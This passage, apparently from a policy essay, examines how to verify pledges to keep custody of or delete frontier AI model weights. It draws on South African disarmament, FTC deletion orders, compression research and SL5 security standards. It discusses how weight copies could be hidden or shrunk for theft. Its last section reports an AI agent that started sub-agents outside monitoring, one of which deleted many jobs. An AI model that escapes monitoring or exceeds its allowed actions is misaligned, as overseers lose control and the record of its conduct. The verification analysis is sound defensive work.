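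They still had to rely partly on what the South Africans chose to keep. The government finished destroying the programme's documents on March 23, 1993, the day before the announcement, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices. The IAEA reported only that it had found "no indication" that sensitive weapon components remained in usable form. Inspectors later measured small amounts of uranium in thousands of waste drums, which slightly raised the declared stock. The IAEA did not formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until its statement for 2010, some 19 years after the first declaration.

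It is reasonable to believe that South Africa gave up all its bombs, but the uranium balance alone could not have established this, because its margin of error originally covered enough uranium for several bombs. The case was convincing because the balance agreed with the operating records, the interviews and the evidence from the sites, and because the government wanted inspectors to succeed. Much of the physical evidence also still exists. Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) describes a surviving stockpile that inspectors can measure again.

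The information was much harder to account for than the uranium. An independent auditor followed the uranium back to the Atomic Energy Corporation, and Kelley judges that this went well. The auditor did not oversee the destruction of technical documents, and the engineers who dismantled the programme paid little or no attention to its computers and computer codes. Uranium accounting would have revealed a missing bomb core, but it could not reveal whether someone had kept an extra copy of a drawing or a program.

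### What carries over to model weights

Methods for checking a declared secret object carry over well to model weights. A developer could load its weights into a sealed computer that runs an agreed test, or compares the file with a previously published hash, and displays only pass or fail. Zero-knowledge proofs should suit weights better than warheads because, as Philippe and colleagues note, cryptographers developed them for digital data in the 1980s and physicists had to adapt them to solid objects. As with the information barrier, each side would need to know that the other had not tampered with the sealed computer. The check would cover only the copy the developer loaded.

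Accountancy does not work for model weights, because copying a file uses nothing up. Suppose a developer starts the year with one declared copy, receives and sends none, and ends the year with one. The MUF is (1 + 0) − (0 + 1) = 0. If an employee secretly copies the file to a disk in March, every number in the equation stays the same. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. The counterpart to the IAEA's itemised list of nuclear material is a list of the hardware in a data centre, such as chips and storage units. This is sensible because inspectors can count chips, but the list would not show how many copies of a model the storage units held.

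This makes completeness harder to verify for weights than it was for South Africa's bombs. Inspectors could check whether one plant had made more uranium than the government declared. A hidden bomb would have needed up to 60 kg of that uranium, whereas a hidden model needs only a disk, and copying it leaves no production records to audit. South Africa also had good reasons to cooperate, which a developer or state with a secret copy would lack.

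One could reply that inspectors can still account for the computing used in training by reconstructing past chip use from electricity records and operating logs, much as they did with the enrichment plant. For example, a data centre that runs 100,000 chips for 90 days has 216 million chip-hours available. If the developer can show that declared work used 200 million of them, any secret training at that site used at most 16 million.

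Checking training records is a good way to put an upper limit on how many undeclared models a developer could have trained, and it might also confirm that the developer trained a declared model. But a developer can copy a model without training it again, whereas enriching uranium for a second bomb takes about as much work as for the first. At one gigabyte per second, copying a 1-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes and needs almost no computing, so the training records would not show how many copies exist.

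## Which files and records a pledge must cover

The parties to a pledge have to agree on what qualifies as a copy of the model before anyone can count the copies. "The model" could mean a single file with a known hash, or it could also include training checkpoints, versions that customers have adapted, and smaller models trained on its outputs. A developer that destroys the single file and keeps everything else has honoured its pledge under the narrow definition but broken it under the broader one.

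### What training and everyday use leave behind

Developers often keep a copy of a model's weights from the end of the first, long stage of training, as well as the finished version that people use. The earlier version has most of the finished version's abilities but little training to refuse requests, so a pledge that names only the released model could leave out the more dangerous file.

A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days writes 2,160 of them. Developers typically delete most as they go and keep some to study or restart from. A checkpoint from the last few days is nearly as capable as the final model. One from the halfway point is weaker, but its holder can finish the training with about half the original computing.

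Checkpoints are often much larger than the finished model because they include the optimizer state, the extra numbers that the training algorithm needs to carry on where it stopped. The basic update rule uses only the current slope, g = ∂L/∂w. A widely used refinement called Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight, where β₁ and β₂ are constants just below 1:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

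Training software commonly stores two running averages for each weight, which it uses to update the weight, and a high-precision copy of the weight itself. Each of the three takes four bytes, so for a trillion weights these records take up 12 terabytes. Only the high-precision copies can be used to run the model. If a developer files all of these records under "optimizer state" and leaves them off the inventory, the inventory omits a complete copy of the model.

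Running a model creates more copies of its weights. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the software splits it into pieces called shards and loads each onto a different chip. If one copy is split across eight chips, with 125 gigabytes on each, a service with 8,000 chips has 1,000 complete copies in memory. Those copies disappear when the power goes off. But servers often keep the weights file on a local disk so that they can restart quickly, and a crash can cause a machine to write its memory to disk. Backup systems also copy files automatically and may keep the copies for weeks after somebody deletes the original. A cloud host may run its own backups too, in places the customer doesn't know about.

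### Versions made from the weights

A compressed version stores each weight less precisely, for example in half a byte instead of one. It behaves much like the original, although the files look completely different. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, also produces a new file, and that file is full-sized.

Customers often avoid the full-sized file by training a small add-on. Suppose one layer of the model is a table W of 10,000 by 10,000 weights. Low-rank adaptation, the most common method, leaves W alone and learns two thin tables, B (10,000 by 16) and A (16 by 10,000). The adapted layer is

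W′ = W + BA

The original weights, W, contain 100 million numbers. The add-on, made up of B and A, contains 320,000, or 0.32% as many, and is small enough to send by email. It does nothing without the original weights, but if those are freely available, the add-on is the only part worth controlling.

A file of the differences between two models' weights works similarly. In 2023, the researchers who built the chatbot Vicuna from Meta's LLaMA published only such a file, because Meta's licence did not let them pass on LLaMA itself. Anyone who had LLaMA could add the differences to its weights and get Vicuna.

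Merging combines two models of the same shape, usually related ones, by averaging their weights. If a and b are the parents and the merged model is w = (a + b)/2, a developer who kept w and a could destroy every file of b and still recover it almost exactly by calculating b = 2w − a. Recovering b multiplies any rounding error in w by 1/s, where s is b's share of the mixture. If weights are stored to within about 0.2%, b can be recovered from an equal average to within about 0.4%. If b's share were one part in a thousand, the error would be about 200%, too large for the recovered weights to be useful.

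### Materials for rebuilding

Training code and data let a developer repeat the training, but the rerun would probably produce different weights with similar abilities. Training usually starts from random weights, and chips working in parallel add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. The rerun would need a lot of computing, which inspectors have some chance of noticing. A leftover checkpoint is more urgent because it can be used straight away.

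Logs of a model's outputs are useful for distillation, which trains a second model on those outputs. But developers have good reasons to keep such logs. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company requires 30-day retention of customer data from that model to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A pledge to destroy all outputs immediately would conflict with such monitoring, and it wouldn't affect the outputs that customers have saved.

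If a model survives, some of its training data may remain recoverable from it even after the original files are destroyed. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law review article on orders to destroy models, cites researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. The owner can also use a surviving model to help train the next one, for instance by generating training examples.

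It makes sense for a pledge to list the materials for rebuilding a model separately from its weights, because developers reuse most of their code and data across models. A promise to destroy everything that could help recreate one model might require a developer to destroy much of what it needs for its other models.

### When two files count as the same model

The parties could define the model by its hash, by descent or by ability, and the choice changes which files count in nearly every difficult case. A hash definition covers only files whose hash matches the registered one. A descent definition covers any file made from the original weights, directly or through other files. An ability definition covers any file that scores above an agreed level on an agreed test.

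| Case | Same hash | Descent from the weights | Similar ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original with one bit changed | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A copy that its owner has trained to fail the test | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A customer's fine-tuned version | Not covered | Covered | Usually covered |
| A student trained on the model's outputs | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it learned enough |
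| An average of the model and another one | Not covered | Covered | Depends on the result |
| A rival's model, trained independently to the same level | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A hash works well for identifying a file that the prover has declared, but it is a bad way to define what the prover has promised to destroy. If the prover changes one bit of the file or saves it in another format, the hash changes and the pledge no longer covers the file.

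A test of a model's abilities deals with such changes, but it also covers models that the prover has never possessed, and no developer can promise to delete a rival's work. The test also misses a weakened copy that further training could restore. Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" models fills that gap by including any system that someone could modify into a dangerous one. That category is reasonable for deciding which models states should not build, but it is hard to apply to a particular file because the verifier has to predict what someone could turn the file into.

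Descent from the developer's weights is the best test of whether a pledge covers a customer's fine-tuned model. The customer's file contains the developer's work in altered form, and further training may restore whatever the customer removed. The developer therefore has to include the file in a custody claim, even if the customer regards the model as its own product.

A student model, which is trained on another model's outputs, is harder to cover. Its makers may never have had the original model's weights, so a rule that traces descent only through weights would miss it. The parties could also count training on outputs as descent, but people post chatbot answers all over the web, and most new language models learn from web text, so nearly every new model would then descend from every popular older one. A narrower rule could cover only students whose makers deliberately collected the outputs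 for training. Applying it would require records of how the student was trained, since the makers' purpose can't be determined from the weights.

A pledge that covers every model descended from the forbidden one is arguably too broad when models are merged by averaging their weights. It would cover a merged model containing only one part in a thousand of the forbidden model, and deleting that merged model may destroy someone else's lawful property. A sensible exception would exclude a merged model from the pledge if nobody could recover the forbidden parent from it and it had gained none of the parent's distinctive abilities.

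Of the three options, the best way to define what a custody or deletion pledge covers is by descent from the weights, with hashes to identify the declared files and a separate clause for student models. The main weakness of this definition is that a file doesn't show which weights it came from, so the verifier must rely on records or on statistical tests of whether two models are related.

### Orders to delete models

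American regulators have also defined models by descent, but from data instead of weights. Wilf-Townsend traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested information from Facebook users. The order covered algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part," from that information.

The order against Everalbum used similar wording and separately covered "face embeddings", the lists of numbers that software computes from a photo of a face. If another law required the company to keep any material, the company had to describe the material to the FTC, name the law, and swear to a further statement once the obligation ended. But JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, points out that Everalbum had also marketed its technology to businesses. The order did not require Everalbum to find out which businesses had received a model or to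 ask them to delete it.

The company formerly called Weight Watchers accepted a similar order over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. A federal court approved the order on March 3, 2022, according to the FTC. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, quotes the order's definition, which covered anything built even partly with "Personal Information Collected from Children" through the app. The deadline and the sworn statement matched Everalbum's. According to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, the company had to delete a model even if most of its training data was lawful, and it also faced ten years of compliance reporting.

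The FTC's *Decision and Order* against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further. The FTC had accused the company of using a facial-recognition system that wrongly identified customers as criminals. The order gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the photos and videos, along with any models derived from them, and to confirm the deletion under oath. Within 60 days, Rite Aid had to identify the third parties that had received any of this material, tell them to delete it, and demand written confirmation. It then had to forward their replies to the FTC.

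This was an improvement because it addressed copies outside the company's control. But the clause exempted government bodies that had received the material, and it set no penalty for a recipient that ignored the request. It also depended on Rite Aid knowing who had copies. The definitions were broad, but the proof was mostly a sworn statement, and neither this clause nor the one in the Everalbum order required an inventory of files, hashes, or evidence from storage systems.

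Other orders were narrower. Wilf-Townsend reports that the camera company Ring could keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible". Amazon could keep the models it had already trained on children's Alexa recordings, and faced limits only on future training.

### When deletion is proportionate

Wilf-Townsend calls the usual wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because any amount of unlawful data means the whole model must be destroyed. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion, so Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009% of that data. If using them had been unlawful, the rule would still require destroying GPT-4. Wilf-Townsend argues that a remedy this severe could discourage useful work and let anyone with a small claim extract a large settlement.

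Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts begin with a rough estimate of the model's value and of how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of the value did, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, a court should consider whether the developer knowingly broke the law, what harm the model would do if it were kept, and how much deleting it would hurt the developer and others. The court should also consider milder remedies, such as output filters or further training. Wilf-Townsend compares the problem to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts often let the building stand and award the neighbour money if the builder made an honest mistake and removal would be very expensive.

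This test is a fair way to decide what a company deserves to lose. It would not suit a treaty to destroy a dangerous model, because the danger comes from the whole model, regardless of how much any one dataset contributed. A court that follows the test might also order a developer to delete its model but let a customer keep a fine-tuned version made in good faith. This is a problem for verification, because everyone could comply fully while a usable derivative remained.

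Orders also rarely bind people who were not part of the case. In Wilf-Townsend's example, an order telling Meta to delete LLaMA would not reach the millions of copies that other people already have.

### How export rules have defined weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer had published them. The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies were due to start complying.

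A threshold based on training has an advantage over a hash because changing the file doesn't change how much computing went into it. But on a literal reading, it can exclude capable checkpoints and student models. If a full training run takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, a checkpoint saved after 0.9 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, although it might have most of the final model's abilities. A student trained with a hundredth of the computing would not need one either, however much it had learned.

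The 2026 controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 identified the models by name. According to Anthropic, the June order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. The letter withdrawing the controls, as quoted by Cybersecurity News, also ended the licence requirement for any "deemed export" of "the Mythos or Fable models". In American law, a deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. A company could therefore breach such a rule by giving a foreign engineer access to the weights without a licence, even if no file left the building, so this kind of non-transfer claim has to cover who can access the weights as well as where they are kept.

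A product name is enough to identify a service that its owner can switch off, but it doesn't establish whether an unreleased checkpoint or a student model trained on Fable's outputs is also a "Fable model". A state that wanted proof about weight files would need to list each artifact the pledge covers. The methods in the table below can locate these artifacts only where the verifier has access or somebody kept honest records.

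| Artifact | What its holder can recover | How a verifier could locate it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The full model, ready to run | Search declared storage for files that match the registered hash |
| Checkpoint | A model close to the final one, or a head start on training | Compare the training log's record of saves with the files and deletions |
| Optimizer state | The ability to resume training smoothly, and often a precise copy of the weights | Look for files several times larger than the model |
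| Compressed version | Nearly all of the model's abilities | Search for large unexplained files and run them |
| Fine-tuned version | An adapted model, and perhaps abilities that its maker tried to remove | Check customer accounts and records of training jobs |
| Add-on or file of differences | The adapted model, if the holder also has the original | Check records of training jobs, since the file may be too small to stand out |
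| Merged model | A working mixture, and perhaps one parent if the holder has the other | Check records of merging, then test for relationship to the parents |
| Shards in chip memory | The full model, if the holder collects a complete set before the power goes off | Check which chips the operator assigned to the model |
| Backup or crash file | Whatever the machine held when it made the copy | Examine backup catalogues and storage bills |
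| Copy at a cloud host or partner | The full model | Follow contracts and transfer logs, then inspect the recipient |
| Training code and data | A similar model, after paying for the computing again | Examine code repositories and data stores |
| Logs of outputs | Material for training a student | Check the developer's retention settings; copies saved by users are mostly out of reach |
| Distilled student | Some of the original's abilities | Check the student's training records and compare its behaviour |

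## How small and easy to hide a frontier model is

Several of the artifacts in that table are complete working models, and how hard they are to find depends partly on how much space they take up. The size S of a weights file, in bytes, depends on the number of weights N and the number of bits b that store each one. There are eight bits in a byte, so

S = N × b / 8

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up 2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The published files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

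### Current models and the storage they need

Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reports that Moonshot called K3 the world's largest open-weight system, meaning the largest whose weights anyone can download. The table gives the formula's results for K3 and four other recent open models, including two from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs.

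| Model | Weights | Size at 16 bits | Size at 8 bits | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4.8 TB | 2.4 TB | 1.2 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

Barnett's figure of about 1 terabyte for the top open models is therefore already a little low. But file sizes have grown more slowly than the number of weights. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, Willison (July 2025) thought that Kimi K2, with 1 trillion weights in 959 gigabytes, might be the largest open-weight model yet. K3 has 2.8 times as many weights, but its files are only 1.6 times as large because Moonshot now stores each weight in a little over half the space.

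Outsiders don't know how large the leading closed models are, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the number of weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that a model like GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, which would take up 3.6 terabytes. That is a guess about an old model, and the newest ones could be several times larger or somewhat smaller. A model with 100 trillion weights, far more than any in the table, would take up 50 terabytes at 4 bits per weight.

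All of these sizes are small compared with the storage on sale in 2026. The largest microSD cards hold 2 terabytes, enough for K3 as published, measure 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, and cost a few hundred dollars. A laptop drive the size of a stick of chewing gum can hold 8 terabytes, enough for any model in the table at 16 bits, and costs perhaps a thousand dollars or more. The largest data-centre drives are much more expensive, but they hold over 100 terabytes in a case about 10 centimetres long, enough for even the imaginary model with 100 trillion weights. Prices change with the memory market, but even a tenfold rise wouldn't matter to somebody hiding a file that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

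### How quantisation shrinks a model

Engineers call it quantisation when they store each weight in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, and four bits can distinguish only 16. In a simple version, software takes a group of 32 weights, chooses a step size s that suits the group, and replaces each weight w with the nearest whole number of steps q:

w ≈ s × q

If the step size s is 0.05, a weight of 0.12 becomes 2 steps, which the model later uses as 0.10. A weight of −0.31 becomes −6 steps, or −0.30. The file stores the number of steps q for each weight and one s for each group of weights. If s is 8 bits, sharing it among 32 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Overhead like this helps explain why K3's files are larger than 1.4 terabytes.

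Quantisation is lossy compression, like saving a photo as a JPEG, so nobody can recover the exact original weights from the smaller file. A zip file preserves every bit but saves much less space, because most of the digits in the weights look random. Models tolerate the rounding in quantisation because each unit adds up thousands of products, and many of the small errors cancel out. Developers can also prepare a model for rounding during training, as Moonshot AI did according to its *Kimi K3* model card.

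Reducing a model's weights to 4 bits can do too little damage to notice. AMD's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B Quark MXFP4*, a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8, scored 97.49% on a set of school maths problems, the same as the 8-bit version. This isn't strong evidence, because the problems are too easy to separate good models from slightly damaged ones.

Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, ran harder tests at lower precision. They used Kimi K2.5, which, like most large open models, contains many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each word. Different words need different experts, so the file has to include them all. The released version takes up 595 gigabytes and stores each expert weight in about 4.5 bits. They compared three methods that reduced this to between 2.13 and 2.75 bits, the best of which deleted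 half the experts. The compressed models kept 94% to 98% of the original's average score on six standard tests.

The losses were larger on difficult problems. With Lee and colleagues' method, at 2.75 bits per weight, the model's score fell from 95.7% to 84.7% on a mathematics competition and from 89.5% to 76.5% on graduate-level science questions. When compressed with an older method, the model scored only 7% on the competition and usually kept writing until it reached its output limit. So a trillion-weight model can shrink to about 340 gigabytes and remain very capable, but it will be noticeably worse at the hardest work, and its performance depends heavily on the compression method.

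### The claim of 16 to 100 times

The methods above have to produce a model that runs efficiently straight away. Someone who only wants to store or move the weights can accept a smaller file that takes a lot of computation to repair before use. Brown and colleagues studied how much further compression can go in that case, and say attackers could make the weights 16 to 100 times smaller "with minimal trade-offs". They compressed two small Qwen2 models, retrained them briefly to repair the damage, and tested them on multiple-choice knowledge questions where guessing scores 25%.

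| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
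| 7 billion weights | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The claim of 16 times comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which lost only 1.6 percentage points on the knowledge test. But going from 16 bits to 1.15 is a reduction of about 14 times, and the model degraded more than that test suggests. Brown and colleagues also measured how well it predicted ordinary web text, and its loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell from about 3.8% to 2.5%. The retraining did not supply the surviving knowledge, though, because random weights given the same retraining scored no better than guessing.

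The larger model did much worse. At 1.52 bits it lost 22 points, about half of its lead over guessing. It received only 50 million tokens of retraining, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model. An attacker who retrained it for longer could plausibly recover more of the loss, but the experiment didn't test this.

The most extreme figure is a reduction of 160 times, to 0.1 bits per weight, for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Brown and colleagues did not test what the compressed model could do. They measured the average squared difference between the original weights wᵢ and the compressed weights ŵᵢ:

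error = (1/N) × Σ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ)²

A low error is a poor guide to a model's ability, because some weights matter far more than others but all count equally toward the error. The error also depends on the size of the original weights. If a typical weight is 0.01, replacing every weight with zero would destroy the model but produce an error of only 0.0001. A reduction of 100 times therefore remains speculative. The evidence supports a reduction of about 14 times with modest damage for one very small model, and 5 to 7 times with losses of 5 to 9 points for a somewhat larger one.

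Some evidence suggests that larger models lose less when compressed. Lee and colleagues applied their method to models with 30 billion, 397 billion and 1 trillion weights, which kept 89%, 94% and 96% of their average scores, respectively. The largest model had an advantage in this comparison because its original was already a 4-bit version and so had less to lose. Brown and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their error measure. They also tried training a model to resist compression, but its compressed weights took up only 3% to 10% more storage space.

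Ratios that start from 16 bits are also less relevant to models that developers already publish at 4 bits. Compressing K3 from its present size to 1.15 bits per weight would make it about four times smaller, or 0.4 terabytes, though the model might not work afterwards. Sending the weights over a network would take a quarter of the time, which could matter a lot, but hiding them would be hardly any easier because K3 already fits on a memory card.

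### What a physical search could find

Unlike a warhead or an enrichment plant, an unplugged memory card emits no radiation, uses no power, gives off no heat and needs no special building. No instrument can detect from outside whether it holds a frontier model or photos.

Inspectors can find storage devices, at least in a small area. X-ray machines show them in luggage, and police forces have trained dogs to recognise their smell. But ordinary offices and homes are full of such devices, so finding one proves very little. In a data centre with 10,000 drives of 10 terabytes each, a copy of K3 would take up less than 0.002% of the space, and nobody would notice it from the total amount of data stored.

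The inspectors would then have to read each device, which an honest host could allow. But an encrypted drive looks the same as one that has been wiped by filling it with random data. A host can therefore claim that an encrypted drive has been wiped, and the inspectors can't disprove this by examining it. They could insist on removing or destroying every unexplained drive, which is reasonable at a few agreed sites but not across a country.

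A hidden copy is easier to detect once somebody runs it, because even a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 needs at least eight of the large data-centre chips listed in vLLM's guide, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*. Until then, the copy can stay in unpowered storage for years. Flash memory may eventually lose data without power, but the holder can copy the file to a new card, so a verifier can't count on the data being lost.

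### Whether growth will make models harder to steal

One could argue that this problem will shrink as models grow. A 50-terabyte file is harder to take than a 1-terabyte one. Commercial AI products also increasingly depend on things outside the weights, such as search tools, databases, software that coordinates many agents, and code written for one company's chips. A thief who got only the weights would have an incomplete product and might struggle to find enough hardware to run it.

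For physical copies, growth in file size is the weakest part of this argument. If Moonshot's models kept growing by a factor of 2.8 a year, as they did between K2 and K3, the company would have a model with about 61 trillion weights by mid-2029, which would take up 31 terabytes at 4 bits per weight. Two releases from one company are a poor basis for a forecast, but a single data-centre drive sold today could hold that model, and storage will probably improve. Growth should do more to slow theft over a network, unless the developer's network capacity grows just as quickly.

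The surrounding systems are a better reason to expect theft to become harder, but a thief can replace many of them. For example, vLLM is free software that runs many open models, and a capable group could adapt such software to a stolen one. The thief might need months to replace the missing parts and might lose some performance, but would still spend much less than it takes to train a frontier model.

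None of this helps a verifier who suspects the developer itself. A developer that keeps a secret copy also has the code, the databases, the chips and the staff who know how to use them. It can leave all of those in place for its permitted models and hide only the weights.

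## Custody records, secure storage and attestation

Because a hidden copy is hard to find, a developer that wants to support a custody claim should keep records from the moment the weights exist. Suppose a developer trains a 1-terabyte model at one site over 90 days and saves 2,160 hourly checkpoints. It deletes 2,140 of them, keeps the other 20 and the finished model, and later copies the finished model to a second site. The developer has to account for all of these files and every copy anyone made of them.

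### Starting with the first checkpoint

The simplest record is a registry of hashes. Each time the training software saves a checkpoint, it computes the file's hash and stores it with the time and place. The 2,160 hashes take up about 69 kilobytes, which the developer can send to the verifier. If inspectors later find a file on a disk, they can hash it and check whether the developer registered it.

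The developer also needs a log of who opened, copied, moved or deleted each file. To prevent anyone from quietly rewriting the log, the software can link its entries together. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is a hash function, the software computes

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Each value of c therefore depends on every entry so far. The developer sends the latest value to the verifier every day. If someone edits entry 40 a month later, c₄₀ and every later value will change and no longer match the verifier's values. Engineers call a log like this tamper-evident. It exposes edits, but if someone copies the weights and never logs the copy, the values will still match.

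A rule that two people must approve each access would be more useful to a verifier if the verifier could appoint one of them, but that person would have to stay on site and might learn the developer's secrets.

Sealed storage suits copies that nobody is using. Inspectors could watch staff write the 20 checkpoints to disks, lock the disks in a safe and seal the door. A model in use can't be locked away because it has to receive requests and send answers. But the developer can keep it in a few guarded rooms, so the verifier has fewer doors, cables and people to watch. Guarding rooms works better for weights than for ideas because, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out, nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation.

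| Safeguard | What it shows in the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash registry | The files in storage match ones the developer registered | Whether anyone copied them |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has edited the entries for the 2,140 deletions | Whether the deletions really happened, and whether someone made a copy without logging it |
| Approval by two people | Two named people approved the transfer to the second site | Whether the same two people also made a secret copy |
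| Sealed safe | Nobody has opened the safe since the inspectors sealed it | What happened to the 20 checkpoints before that |
| Two declared sites | Where the verifier should expect to find the weights | Whether there are copies anywhere else |

All of this depends on starting early. If monitoring begins on day 60, the developer has already saved 1,440 checkpoints. Inspectors can hash the ones that remain and track all of the next 720. But if an employee copied a checkpoint on day 59, whoever has it could finish the training with about a third of the original computing, and the records from day 60 onwards would look the same as if no copy had been made. For a model that has already finished training, the missing period is the whole training run. A developer could reduce the problem with little effort by giving outsiders its hashes and daily log values now, before any agreement exists. It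 could then no longer change those records, though it could still have left things out.

### RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

Most discussion of how well a developer protects its weights uses the five security levels from RAND's 2024 study. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers mapped 38 kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each was. They defined each level by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

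| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
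| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The institute hosts a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5, and it acknowledges that current best practice falls short. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft standard. It concentrates on what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so that they can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

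Under the draft, the weights of the most sensitive models are kept in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is an isolated network inside a single building, with no connection to any other enclave. Hardware caps the flow of outgoing data, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training and inference, happens inside the enclave. The machines run only code that the company has tested and signed.

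The physical rules resemble those for rooms where governments keep secret intelligence. Staff enter through interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. The equipment racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and every operation on the weights needs two approvals, at least one from a person with the highest of five clearance levels. The AI chips must resist tampering, and the company must continuously check their attestations and keep the results in a tamper-evident log.

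These rules would make a custody record much easier to keep, because there would be few places to watch and few people with access to the weights. They would also be hard to comply with. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the single-building rule may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help.

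The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a site complies. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Even government accreditation might do little to reassure a rival state, which could suspect the government itself.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task. It describes SL5 buildings that only run finished models and use links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. RAND believes companies could build them today with proven technology if they accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Such a building could protect the finished model in the example, but the 2,160 checkpoints would already have existed elsewhere.

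Official guidance is at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST released a draft on AI data centres in 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft covers the computing environment but leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to a related project. A custody claim depends heavily on all three.

### What Anthropic discloses about its own security

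Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that protect its model weights. For example, a second employee must approve requests for access, staff devices run only approved software, and technical rules block anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. The company also limits outgoing data and collects its security logs in one place.

Anthropic designed this programme to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminals and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which the report defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This is an honest description of the security's limits, but a verifier would worry most about the excluded attackers.

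The company published a second report in August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, Anthropic kept the same exclusions and said that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. The company's report again lists ten controls but redacts caveats about six of them, without showing which six. Redacting the caveats makes sense if the aim is to keep thieves from learning about weaknesses, but it also prevents outsiders from telling which controls work as described.

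One incident in the August report shows how a gap in the records can go unnoticed. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that the company's monitoring did not cover, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against. Nothing in rud.is's account suggests that the agents touched any weights, but if one had copied a file instead of deleting jobs, staff might never have found out.

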